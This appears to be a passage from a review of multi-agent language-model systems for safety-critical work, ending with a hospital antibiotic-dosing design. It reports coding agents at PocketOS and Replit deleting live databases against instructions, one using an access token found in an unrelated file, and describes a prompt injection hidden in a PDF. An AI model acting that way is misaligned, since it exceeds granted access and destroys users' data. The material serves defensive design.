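A simpler arrangement can also reduce errors. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of three components to recommend treatment for patients with a suspected stroke caused by a blocked artery. The first summarises the patient's notes. The second leads the model through four diagnostic steps that specialists drew from clinical guidelines. The third restricts the answer to four options: a clot-dissolving drug, mechanical removal of the clot, standard medical treatment, or a finding that the patient hasn't had this kind of stroke.

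Every case follows the same path, and no component checks or overrules another. The chain is therefore more of a pipeline than a hierarchy, and becomes a hierarchy only when a physician reviews the result.

Yan and colleagues tested it on 1,776 past cases from two Chinese hospitals and 144 published case reports, most of them difficult. They compared several models working alone with the same models inside the chain. The share of cases with a hallucination (invented content) fell from 33.6% to 20.6% on average, and the share with an omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. The best model in the chain, DeepSeek-R1, still hallucinated in 10.9% of cases and left something out in 14.7%. Yan and colleagues think such rates may be acceptable for decision support, but that seems too lenient for a treatment that can cause bleeding in the brain, unless the physician checks the facts as well as the conclusion.

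Treatment accuracy also rose, from 68.5% to 83.0% for DeepSeek-R1. Experiments with the components suggest that the improvement came mainly from the short list of reasoning steps, which added 6.3 percentage points on average, and the fixed options, which added 3.8. The summary added only 0.6. A component that helps with one decision can hurt another in the same case. For identifying the cause of the stroke, the fixed options lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while the summary raised it by 4.1.

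Part of the accuracy gain may come from the answer format. The models working alone answered in free text, which an automated grader had to interpret, while the chain had to choose one of four options. It is harder for the format to explain why hallucinations and omissions also fell.

These figures can't be compared directly with TAO's, because the stroke study counted errors in treatment advice for real patients, whereas TAO was tested mostly on constructed questions about risk and ethics. The stroke study adds evidence that a good part of the benefit can come from giving a model a clear procedure, without any agent supervising another.

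Twelve physicians also took part in a study with 161 new patients. They made the correct treatment decision 88.6% of the time with the model's recommendation and reasoning, compared with 73.1% without them. Junior doctors who weren't stroke specialists improved most, from 60.0% to 84.6%. Yan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.86 with a 95% interval of 2.27 to 3.60. They also report that each case went to one physician, which makes that interval far too narrow, because 161 separate decisions would produce one of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The direction of the effect is still credible, but its size is much less certain than reported.

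The study excluded patients with incomplete information and took place without the pressure of a real emergency. Yan and colleagues want physicians to keep making the final treatment decisions.

### A power grid and a control tower

Outside medicine, a checker can sometimes test against a physical model. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes five agents that respond when a power network goes outside its operating limits. A violation occurs when the voltage at a junction falls below the allowed minimum or rises above the allowed maximum, when a line carries more than its rated load, or when a junction loses its connection to the grid.

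The topology agent reads the network and lists the violations. The planner writes a sequence of actions, under instructions to try switching lines first, then batteries, and to cut customers' power only as a last resort. The executor applies the plan to a simulated copy of the network, using ordinary software that calculates how the electricity would flow. The validator analyses the copy again. If the violations have gone and no new ones have appeared, it approves the plan. Otherwise it reverses the changes and asks the planner for another plan. A summariser then explains the solution to people.

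The validator uses a calculation to judge a case, whereas TAO's higher tiers use more language models. The difference matters because wrong numbers in a model's output look the same as right ones. According to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an operator can't judge such a number without running the trusted tool again, so verified tools should produce the numbers in the first place.

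Zhang and colleagues report that Grid-Agent resolved violations better than the comparison methods in simulations of three standard test networks. They describe the system as exploratory and not ready for use. Their published pseudocode has fewer safeguards than their description. It contains no step that reverses a failed plan, and after the maximum number of attempts it returns the altered network even if violations remain. Anyone building on it would have to fix both problems.

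Software can also check part of a drug order this way. It can calculate kidney function from a blood test and compare the dose with the permitted maximum, the same way every time. But it can't tell whether the chart lists every medicine the patient takes at home. Grid-Agent has a similar limit, since its calculation would be wrong if its model of the network were out of date.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, proposes a design for air traffic control that deals more directly with disagreement between agents. Separate agents track the weather, infer pilots' intentions, detect conflicts and project flight paths. One agent may predict a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the aircraft will separate without intervention. A supervisor agent looks for such contradictions and has the agents reassess before the controller sees the result.

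Another component, the activation governor, then chooses how strongly to respond. It can inform the controller, make a recommendation, make an urgent recommendation, or prepare an action that the controller confirms in a single step. It can't go further, because the controller is legally responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and the agents can only read from the operational systems. In Hildebrandt's example, an aircraft turns to avoid bad weather and comes into conflict with another within four to five minutes. The governor makes an urgent recommendation and shows how controllers resolved similar conflicts.

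Hildebrandt hasn't yet tested the design, and admits that delays from several agents communicating could make its advice useless in an emergency. TAO's 19 seconds would be a noticeable part of four minutes. He also suggests using different models in safety-critical systems, because agents that share a model will probably make correlated errors. Kim, Jeong and colleagues list the same weakness among TAO's limitations.

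### Where these designs fit

Moore's taxonomy describes hierarchies along five axes: who has control, which way information flows, whether roles are fixed, whether the levels work on different timescales, and whether the links between agents can change. The three systems that researchers have tested compare as follows on these axes.

| Axis | TAO | Stroke system | Grid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Shared: any agent can request escalation, the next tier can refuse, and a final agent decides | A fixed sequence, with no agent in charge of another | A fixed cycle in which the validator can reject a plan |
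| Information flow | Upward and sideways, with some feedback downward | Forward only | Forward, and back to the planner after a failure |
| Roles | Chosen for each case, then fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Timescale | The same for all tiers | The same for all components | Nearly the same, though the planner looks several actions ahead |
| Links between agents | Set when the case begins | Permanent | Permanent |

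None of the three makes much use of different timescales, which Moore considers important in industry. In an oil field, a machine that is about to explode should shut itself down without waiting for approval, while a higher level can decide later when to repair it. A hierarchy that had to pass every warning up through the tiers would be dangerous there. A drug order can usually wait, and when it can't, the safe immediate action is normally to hold the dose and call someone.

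Roles are probably the axis that matters most for the medication system. Moore argues that fixed roles make a system easier to verify and explain, because people know which agent is responsible for what, but less able to adapt when the task changes. Al-Refai and colleagues found fixed roles in several designs for power systems, including one that manages a home's energy use. TAO is more flexible than these designs at the start of a case, but just as rigid afterwards.

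A hospital could keep its four fixed agents and borrow one idea from each of the other designs. Ordinary software would check the dose against the patient's kidney function, as Grid-Agent's solver checks a plan. A reviewing agent built on a different model would read the chart as well as the draft, because the draft alone wouldn't show a medicine the record agent had missed. If either check failed, the orchestrator would send the order back once with the reason. If the order failed again, it would go to the physician with both opinions attached, and no agent could block this.

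## Setting limits on what each agent may do

A hospital that doesn't want its dosing agent to contact the pharmacy can write this rule in the agent's prompt, or it can give the agent no login for the pharmacy's software. The written rule works only if the model follows it. The rule is one piece of text among many, so a later message can lead the model to ignore it, and a long history can leave no room for it in the model's input. Without a login, the agent can't send the pharmacy an order, whatever text its model produces.

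Under bounded autonomy, an agent may act without asking, within limits that people set beforehand and that something outside the agent enforces. The simplest way to enforce a limit is to withhold the login the agent would need to exceed it. Another is to add a guardrail, a separate check that blocks or rewrites an agent's output or action before it takes effect.

Written rules help. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in which a language model drafts safety analyses, using 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as citing an invented standard. Adding 21 specific rules to the prompt raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while a general list of principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. Because the rules still failed on one in five of these deliberately difficult requests, such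 rules can't be the only protection against an overdose.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The two most detailed accounts are *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The two writers have opposing interests but agree on most of the technical facts.

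The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. With one command, the agent deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups as well.

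The agent's instructions prohibited irreversible commands that the user hadn't requested. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". The rule the agent later quoted was also badly worded for this case, because it mentioned only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane published the agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking, but this is weak evidence of why it acted, since the model wrote it afterwards, when asked for an explanation.

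In July 2025, before the PocketOS case, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit had wiped a database of more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Railway's customers could undo a deletion for 48 hours if they made it on the company's website, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway later announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that it had extended the delay to both. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the process for creating tokens didn't make that option obvious. Railway recovered the data, although Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the loss was permanent.

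### Seven kinds of limit

Several different limits could have prevented the deletion or made it harmless, and none of them required a better model.

- Role: what the agent's job is, and which decisions belong to someone else. An intent profile describes this in words, but software has to enforce it. The PocketOS agent's job was in the staging environment, and nothing kept it there.
- Data: what the agent may read. The PocketOS agent could open a file containing a token that it had no reason to use.
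- Tools: which software the agent may use, and with how much authority. A token restricted to web addresses couldn't have deleted a database.
- Permitted values: what the agent may enter when it uses a tool. The deletion command could have accepted only volumes that belonged to the staging environment.
- Budget: how many actions, attempts or how much money the agent may use. This limits runaway loops, but it wouldn't have saved PocketOS, where one action was enough.
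- Time: when a permission begins and ends. If the token had expired once Crane finished with the web addresses, it would have been useless to the agent.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the action. A 48-hour delay would have turned the loss of a database into an inconvenience.

A drug dose allows no such delay, so the hospital has to apply its limits earlier, while the order is still a draft.

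### Deriving limits from possible accidents

Limits that people add after an accident tend to cover only that accident. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, is a method for finding the necessary limits before an accident happens. It assumes that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as designed. For example, a record agent might correctly copy a weight in pounds, and a dosing agent might correctly apply to that number a formula that expects kilograms.

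The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as serious injury to a patient, and then the hazards that could lead to them, such as a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Next comes a map of who or what controls each part of the system. A control action is a command or decision that passes from one part to another, and STPA recognises four ways in which it can be unsafe. The analyst considers all four for every control action and writes a constraint to prevent each one that could cause a hazard. For the dosing agent's proposal, the results might look like this:

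| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody provides the action when it is needed | The agent returns neither a dose nor a question, and treatment stalls | The orchestrator alerts the physician after a set time |
| Providing the action causes a hazard | The agent proposes a dose without a recent kidney test | Software rejects any dose that lacks a recent test result |
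| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent proposes a dose before the record agent has finished reading the chart | The dosing agent can't start until the record is complete |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The schedule has no end date, and the antibiotic continues for weeks | The order form requires an end date or a review date |

An agent can hurt the patient by failing to act as well as by acting. People usually think of limits as ways to stop an agent from acting, so the first row is easy to overlook.

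Engineers increasingly use language models to draft these analyses, since the method is slow and repetitive. Tetteh and colleagues point out that nobody had analysed the drafting tools themselves, so they applied STPA to their own. Its controllers were the language model, the software that validates the model's output, a component that compares answers from several models, a gate that controls the release of reports, and the engineer on call. The hazards included:

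- a call to the language model that the tool never logs;
- parts of an analysis that come from different versions of a model without anyone noticing;
- governing rules that change from one run to the next;
- a comparison that shows total disagreement only because the models gave the same items different names;
- a report that goes out by email while it still contains known errors;
- a tampered description of the system that steers the whole analysis.

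The false disagreement fits Leveson's idea well. The comparison worked as programmed, but engineers who saw false alarms every time would probably learn to ignore them.

Tetteh and colleagues turned the hazards into eight constraints and tied each one to a specific piece of code. For instance, the gate stops a report from being emailed or exported as a PDF until the errors are gone or the engineer gives a written reason for overriding the gate. The tool records the reason, and the engineer can always read the faulty draft to repair it.

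Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models could find the eight principles by analysing a description of the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found three. They take this as evidence that the principles follow from the tool's design, but the prompt already contained all eight, which makes the evidence much weaker. The runs without any rules in the prompt provide better evidence, since the weaker pair still found 4.7 principles on average.

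The tool's software creates a blank for every combination of controller, control action and type, and the model must fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a type. But the model also lists the controllers and actions, and an action missing from that list gets no blanks. On the same three systems, the average number of unsafe control actions ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. An engineer who uses such a tool should therefore check the map of controllers first.

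### Permissions that can only narrow

A hospital can set some limits once for every case, but others depend on the task. The record agent needs this patient's chart now and another patient's in an hour, so permanent access to every chart would give it far more than it needs. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that creates a short-lived permission for each action instead.

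A language model drafts the permission, which Zheng and colleagues call a lease. The lease names the operation, its object, the exact values, how often the agent may perform it, when it expires, and how far the agent may delegate it. Ordinary software then accepts or rejects the lease before the action has any effect. The model has no authority of its own and can ask only for what the user allowed or less. When an agent delegates a sub-task, the worker's permissions must be narrower than the agent's own.

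The checker also tests where each value came from. IntentCap distinguishes four sources: the user's request, the instructions for the workflow, the technical description of each tool, and whatever the agent reads or receives while working. Each source may fill only certain fields. In Zheng and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named online project. One PDF contains hidden instructions to post the report in an attacker's project instead. A list of banned sites wouldn't catch this, because the attacker's project looks like an ordinary destination. IntentCap rejects the action because the destination has to come from the user's request, and the attacker's project isn't in it.

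The same rule prevents some innocent mistakes. If an agent misread a table heading as the name of the project, the checker would reject that too. In a hospital, the patient's identity would have to come from the physician's open session, so a name in a misfiled letter couldn't redirect the order to another patient.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted none of the unsafe ones. It also allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate test. When they merged the four sources into one, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). Most of the protection therefore seems to depend on tracking where values come from.

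These results are preliminary and come from recorded events, so no attacker could adapt to the checker. Zheng and colleagues leave such attacks, and how much the checks slow an agent down, to future work. The design also relies on software that labels each source correctly, which is hard when a user pastes a document into a message.

For drug orders, a bigger limitation is that a value can come from the right source and still be wrong. The agent also has to work out the dose from the chart, so the physician's request contains no dose for the checker to compare it with. IntentCap could make sure that the order is for the right patient and antibiotic, but the hospital would still need its software check on the dose.

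### Combining the guarantees of several layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how safe a hospital's several such checks are together. Each layer of checks has a contract that guarantees a certain property with a certain probability, provided the layer's assumption holds. The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next.

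Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's policies before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a visit during a rest period, and it passes limits such as a maximum speed down to the next layer. The operational layer checks whether the robot is approved to act in the current conditions. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The functional layer controls the robot's movement, so it stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the force of its arm. If furniture blocks the way in room 18, the functional layer reports this upward and the system makes a new plan.

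To calculate the combined probability, let Gᵢ be the event that layer i keeps its guarantee. By the definition of conditional probability, P(G₁ ∩ G₂) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁), where the last term is the probability that layer 2 keeps its guarantee when layer 1 has kept its own. Applying the definition again for each further layer gives the chain rule, here for four layers:

P(all hold) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ ∩ G₂) × P(G₄ | G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ G₃)

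If every factor is 0.99, their product is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so about 39 in a thousand cases would break at least one guarantee. If 0.99 is the minimum for each factor, 0.961 is a minimum for the whole system. To reach 0.999 overall, each of the four layers would need about 0.99975.

The chain rule doesn't require the layers to fail independently. If the hospital knows only how often each layer fails overall, it can subtract the sum of the failure rates from 1 to get the minimum probability that every layer works. For four layers that each fail 1% of the time, that minimum is 0.96, which is the probability in the worst case, when no two layers ever fail together.

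This calculation counts any broken guarantee as a failure, because each layer protects against something different. A set of backup layers, by contrast, fails only when every layer fails. Suppose two checks each fail 1% of the time. If they always fail together, both hold in 99% of cases, slightly better than the 98.01% for independent checks, but neither can catch what the other misses. A hospital that wants one check to back up another should care less about the combined bound than about how often both fail on the same order.

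Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum because the necessary information becomes available at three times: before the agent observes the world, after it does, and during the action. This is a good reason to check at all three times but a weaker reason to insist on three separate layers, since they accept that one component could contain all three stages. A drug order also has no moving arm to control, so the third stage would be quite different in a pharmacy.

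They name three open problems:

- Estimating the probabilities. Standard methods assume independent samples, but each step of an agent depends on earlier ones, and the same request can produce different plans. Even with independent cases, showing that one layer reaches 0.99 with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases in a row without a failure, and 0.99975 takes about 12,000. A new model version means starting again.
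- Coping with change. In an ordinary contract, the guarantee lapses as soon as the assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually instead, but this requires a measure of how far an agent's behaviour has moved from what the designers tested. For behaviour expressed in language, no adequate measure exists.
- Extending the method to several agents. The user layer checks a plan against one person's request, and nothing certifies the messages that agents send each other. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a fourth layer that would trace every instruction back to a verified person.

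The third problem affects every system with an orchestrator and workers, including the hospital's. Until someone solves it, 0.961 only illustrates how small failure rates add up, and no hospital should quote such a figure as the measured safety of its system.

### Enforced limits in patient care

At least one hospital already limits what an agent may say about drug doses. *Real-World Analysis of Organ Transplantation-Specific Agent Based on Large Language Model* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Doctor Xiao Yi, an agent that answers questions from transplant patients of a hospital in Wuhan, China. These patients take drugs that keep the immune system from attacking the new organ. If a patient asks about changing the dose of such a drug or combining it with another, the agent must not recommend anything and instead shows a standard warning to consult a physician or pharmacist. It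 directs patients with a temperature above 38.5 °C, black stool or sudden chest pain to immediate medical care. g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients, has a similar guardrail against giving individual medical advice.

Zeng and colleagues analysed 1,288 interactions with the agent from June to December 2025, about 5% of which concerned medication. Their results cover when patients used the agent, what they asked and how satisfied they were, but not how often it gave dosing advice despite the ban. They call the agent safe and reliable, but these results can't establish that. Patients may also ignore the agent's warning to call a doctor, since many use it partly to avoid disturbing one. Of 152 patients surveyed, 60.5% gave this as a reason for using the agent outside working hours, and usage peaked at four in the morning.

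*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tests a guardrail that applies 15 fixed rules to a model's medical answers. The model must attach a form to each answer stating the type of answer, the model's confidence, what information is missing and which patient's data it used. Ordinary software then allows the answer, returns it to the model for repair, blocks it or escalates it to a clinician.

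Several of the rules would suit a dosing agent. If the model uses a tool with the wrong patient's identifier, the software blocks the answer and doesn't allow a second attempt. If an answer contains a specific dose but the form describes it as general education, the software sends it back for repair. A treatment recommendation can't go through while the form lists missing information. After two failed repairs, the software escalates the case.

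The researchers ran each test with and without a handoff. With a handoff, the user received a message to consult a clinician instead of any answer that the software had blocked or escalated. Without one, the user received the answer anyway. The table gives the results on 200 invented cases for the version of the guardrail that the researchers recommend.

| Model | Rule violations without the guardrail | With guardrail and handoff | With guardrail, no handoff | Answers allowed through |
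|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 51.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The weaker models depended heavily on the handoff because they often failed to repair their own answers. With a simpler guardrail that blocked answers but didn't attempt repairs, Qwen's violation rate reached 82.0% when there was no handoff. These small models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

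The low rates with a handoff mainly show that the software works as intended, because they measure violations of the rules that the guardrail itself enforces. To check whether the answers were medically sound, an emergency physician reviewed 50 results from a larger Llama model without knowing what the guardrail had done. Of the 30 answers that the guardrail had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them potentially catastrophic. The errors included misread laboratory results, an unsuitable drug and a missed neurological emergency.

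Five out of 30 is 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 34%. Another physician might also have judged differently. Even 7% would be too high for answers that nobody else checks. In the same cases, the guardrail and handoff had reduced rule violations to 0.0%.

### What tight limits cost

A system can avoid every dangerous action by doing very little. Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer that blocked everything would satisfy their safety guarantees. In the physician's review, none of the 20 replacement messages was potentially harmful, but all lacked critical information because they only told the user to consult someone else. Such a message can still be dangerous for a patient who needs an answer quickly.

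In the table above, the same rules stopped nearly half of Qwen's answers and fewer than 2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the share of answers stopped seems to depend largely on the model. A hospital that finds its limits too restrictive might therefore do better to replace the model than to loosen the rules.

The drawbacks of a limit also depend on where it applies. A ban on a whole topic, like the transplant agent's, blocks good advice along with bad. A limit on the final irreversible step still lets the agent read, calculate and draft. Railway's 48-hour delay has almost no effect on its customers unless they need the space immediately. For the medication order, the hospital can let the dosing agent work out a dose as long as it can't send one to the pharmacy.

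Some patients need a dose outside the usual range, and a rule with no exceptions would harm them. The physician should be able to override the range by giving a written reason, much as the engineer in Tetteh et al. can release a report with known errors. The agent should not have this option, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

### Limits for the dosing agent

For the 74-year-old patient, the hospital could set the dosing agent's limits as follows:

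| Kind | Limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Propose a dose and schedule for the antibiotic that the physician chose | The form has no field for another drug or for changes to current medicines |
| Data | Read only this patient's weight, allergies, kidney tests and medicines | The record system takes the patient's identity from the physician's session |
| Tools | Use the kidney-function calculator and the hospital's dosing guide | The agent has no login for the ordering or pharmacy software |
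| Permitted values | Stay within the hospital's range for this drug and this level of kidney function, and give no dose if the weight or a recent kidney test is missing | Ordinary software repeats the calculation and rejects anything else |
| Budget | Make one proposal and one correction | The harness counts the attempts, then sends the case to the physician |
| Time | Stop when the proposal is complete or a new kidney result arrives | The permission expires, and a new result requires a new proposal |
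| Reversibility | Produce only a draft | The pharmacy's software accepts nothing without the physician's signature |

The agent's prompt should state the same limits, so the agent doesn't waste its two attempts on proposals the software will reject. Someone also has to keep the hospital's dosing ranges up to date, because the software will enforce an outdated range as strictly as a current one.

None of these limits would catch a wrong number that looks normal. If the chart gives the patient's weight as 85 kilograms when she weighs 58, the agent and the software will both calculate from 85, and the dose will pass every check.

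## How errors spread between agents, and when a hierarchy contains them

The wrong weight of 85 kilograms would lead to a wrong dose even if no agent made a mistake. An agent's own errors can spread in the same way, and a longer task has more points where they can start.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the steps fail independently and no errors are corrected, the task succeeds with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

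A hierarchy can place a checker after each step. The checker's repair rate d is the share of wrong results it corrects, and its harm rate h is the share of right results it spoils. A result is wrong after the check if the checker missed an existing error or introduced a new one, so the effective error rate is:

e′ = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)h

With d = 0.9 and h = 0, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and about 90% of tasks succeed. If the checker also spoils 0.2% of correct results, the error rate per step is about 0.3%, and only 74% of tasks succeed. This small harm rate matters because 99 of every 100 results that reach the checker are correct, so it has far more chances to spoil a result than to repair one.

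The checker helps only while the worker's accuracy is below d/(d + h), which is about 99.78% in this example. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same threshold for rounds of discussion between agents and shows that further rounds only bring accuracy closer to it. With this checker, even unlimited rounds would leave the success rate on the 100-step task at about 80%.

The 37% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, an average error rate of 1% per step over 100 steps is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99%. The success rate would be 0% if every task contained exactly one error, and 99% if one task in a hundred went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors. The 37% figure is therefore an illustration, and a hospital would have to measure how its own system's errors cluster.

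The error rate can also rise during a task, as an agent's history gets longer. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger. With the numbers they choose, its error rate is about 1% at the start, 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Passing the work to fresh agents avoids this growing "attention tax", but each handoff loses some information, which is the "handoff tax".

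They then measured both effects for one model and predicted that a chain of agents handling five steps each would start to outperform a single agent on tasks of about ten steps. The chain outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover point remains untested.

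Anchan and Sen also describe a much longer task, a million-step puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved without an error. Meyerson's team gave agents one step at a time and had several agents vote on each step. By the formula, even a 50% chance of a flawless run would require fewer than one error per million steps. Clinical tasks are rarely as easy to split into separate steps, because a dose may depend on a detail from anywhere in the chart.

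### What the largest comparison found

Kim and colleagues tested the five arrangements, from single to hybrid, in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, office tasks, crafting objects in the game Minecraft, repairing software and working at a command line. Every system had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so a team of agents couldn't score higher just by using more computing.

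The effect of adding agents ranged from a relative gain of 80.8% to a relative loss of 70.0%. The largest gain came in financial analysis, where a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Its workers could study news, company filings and operations at the same time.

The loss came in crafting, where using independent agents instead of a single agent cut the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Every multi-agent arrangement lost at least 39% on this benchmark. Crafting is sequential. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe was quick and every agent could already see the inventory. A drug order is partly parallel and partly sequential, since agents can look up allergies and interactions at the same time but can't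 set the dose before they have the kidney test result.

Across all six benchmarks, the averages were much closer together:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
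| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues measure failures separately from the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4. Their measure, task-level amplification, is E(team)/E(single), where E is the share of tasks a system fails. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than the average success rates imply for most of the arrangements. A single agent already fails more than half the time, so independent agents can't fail even twice as often, let alone 17.2 times.

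Trace-level amplification measures the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the traces, and the main text defines it only in words. By this measure, independent agents waste about four times as much work as centralised ones. This is odd because independent agents don't coordinate at all, and the same study reports their coordination failure rate as 0%.

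In the abstract, Kim and colleagues write only that arrangements without central checking "tend to propagate errors more", but in the body they call the differences catastrophic. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better. When they control for other features of the arrangements, trace-level amplification doesn't significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.658), though it seems to matter more on tasks that a single agent does well. The regression is inconclusive because it uses one amplification value per arrangement for all six benchmarks.

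The counts of factual errors are more useful for judging a hierarchy. Teams whose agents checked each other made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent agents made 4.6% more. Under the centralised arrangement, agents overlooked established facts at a rate of 8.3%, down from a baseline range of 15.8% to 25.2%. Numerical errors fell much less, to 18.3% from a baseline range of 20.9% to 24.1%. An orchestrator would therefore probably be better at noticing an overlooked allergy than a wrong dose, which is another reason to have ordinary software repeat the dose calculation.

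### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to reduce success once a single agent can do more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The regression term for this ceiling has p = 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but p = 0.105 when they account for having only six benchmarks. The result that holds in both analyses comes from a different term, which shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams.

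The 45% figure is uncertain too, because it is calculated from a coefficient that can't be distinguished from zero. On the office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, and a decentralised team still did slightly better, at 66.4%. The general idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less for a team to improve, but 45% shouldn't be used as a cut-off.

The full regression explains only about 37% of the variation in success among configurations it wasn't fitted to (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The full version correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it predicted every time that the hybrid arrangement would be best, and hybrid was never the best.

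### Whether stronger models still need a hierarchy

The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any that Kim and colleagues tested. If the ceiling holds even roughly, a single agent will now outperform a team on many tasks where teams used to do better. The compounding formula also suggests that a checker can make a better model's results worse. If a better model reduces the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, about 90% of 100-step tasks succeed without a checker. Adding the checker that repairs 90% of errors and spoils 0.2% of correct results would lower this to 81%.

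Kim and colleagues tested the three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on web research. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. The Gemini models were weaker alone but gained much more, with Pro rising from 36% to 50% and Flash from 34% to 48%. This fits the idea that teams mainly help weaker agents, but none of the three exceeded 45% alone, so the results don't show what happens above that ceiling.

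Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, from November 2026, covers nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Many published comparisons test a team of agents against one answer from a single model. A fairer comparison has the same model answer several times and uses software to choose the most common answer. Teams had beaten the single answer in 123 comparisons, but they lost that advantage against repeated answers in 53 of them. Across all 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not come out ahead in 74%.

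That average probably overstates the case against teams, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. The gap was also only 1.2 points in the comparisons that controlled a resource such as reasoning tokens. Teams sometimes win by a lot, as in a study cited by Anchan and Sen where GPT-5's score on a task with a lot of background text rose from 57.0 to 96.5 after experts divided up the task. In the same study, repeated answers beat six automatically designed teams almost everywhere. How well the task is divided may matter more than how many agents work on it.

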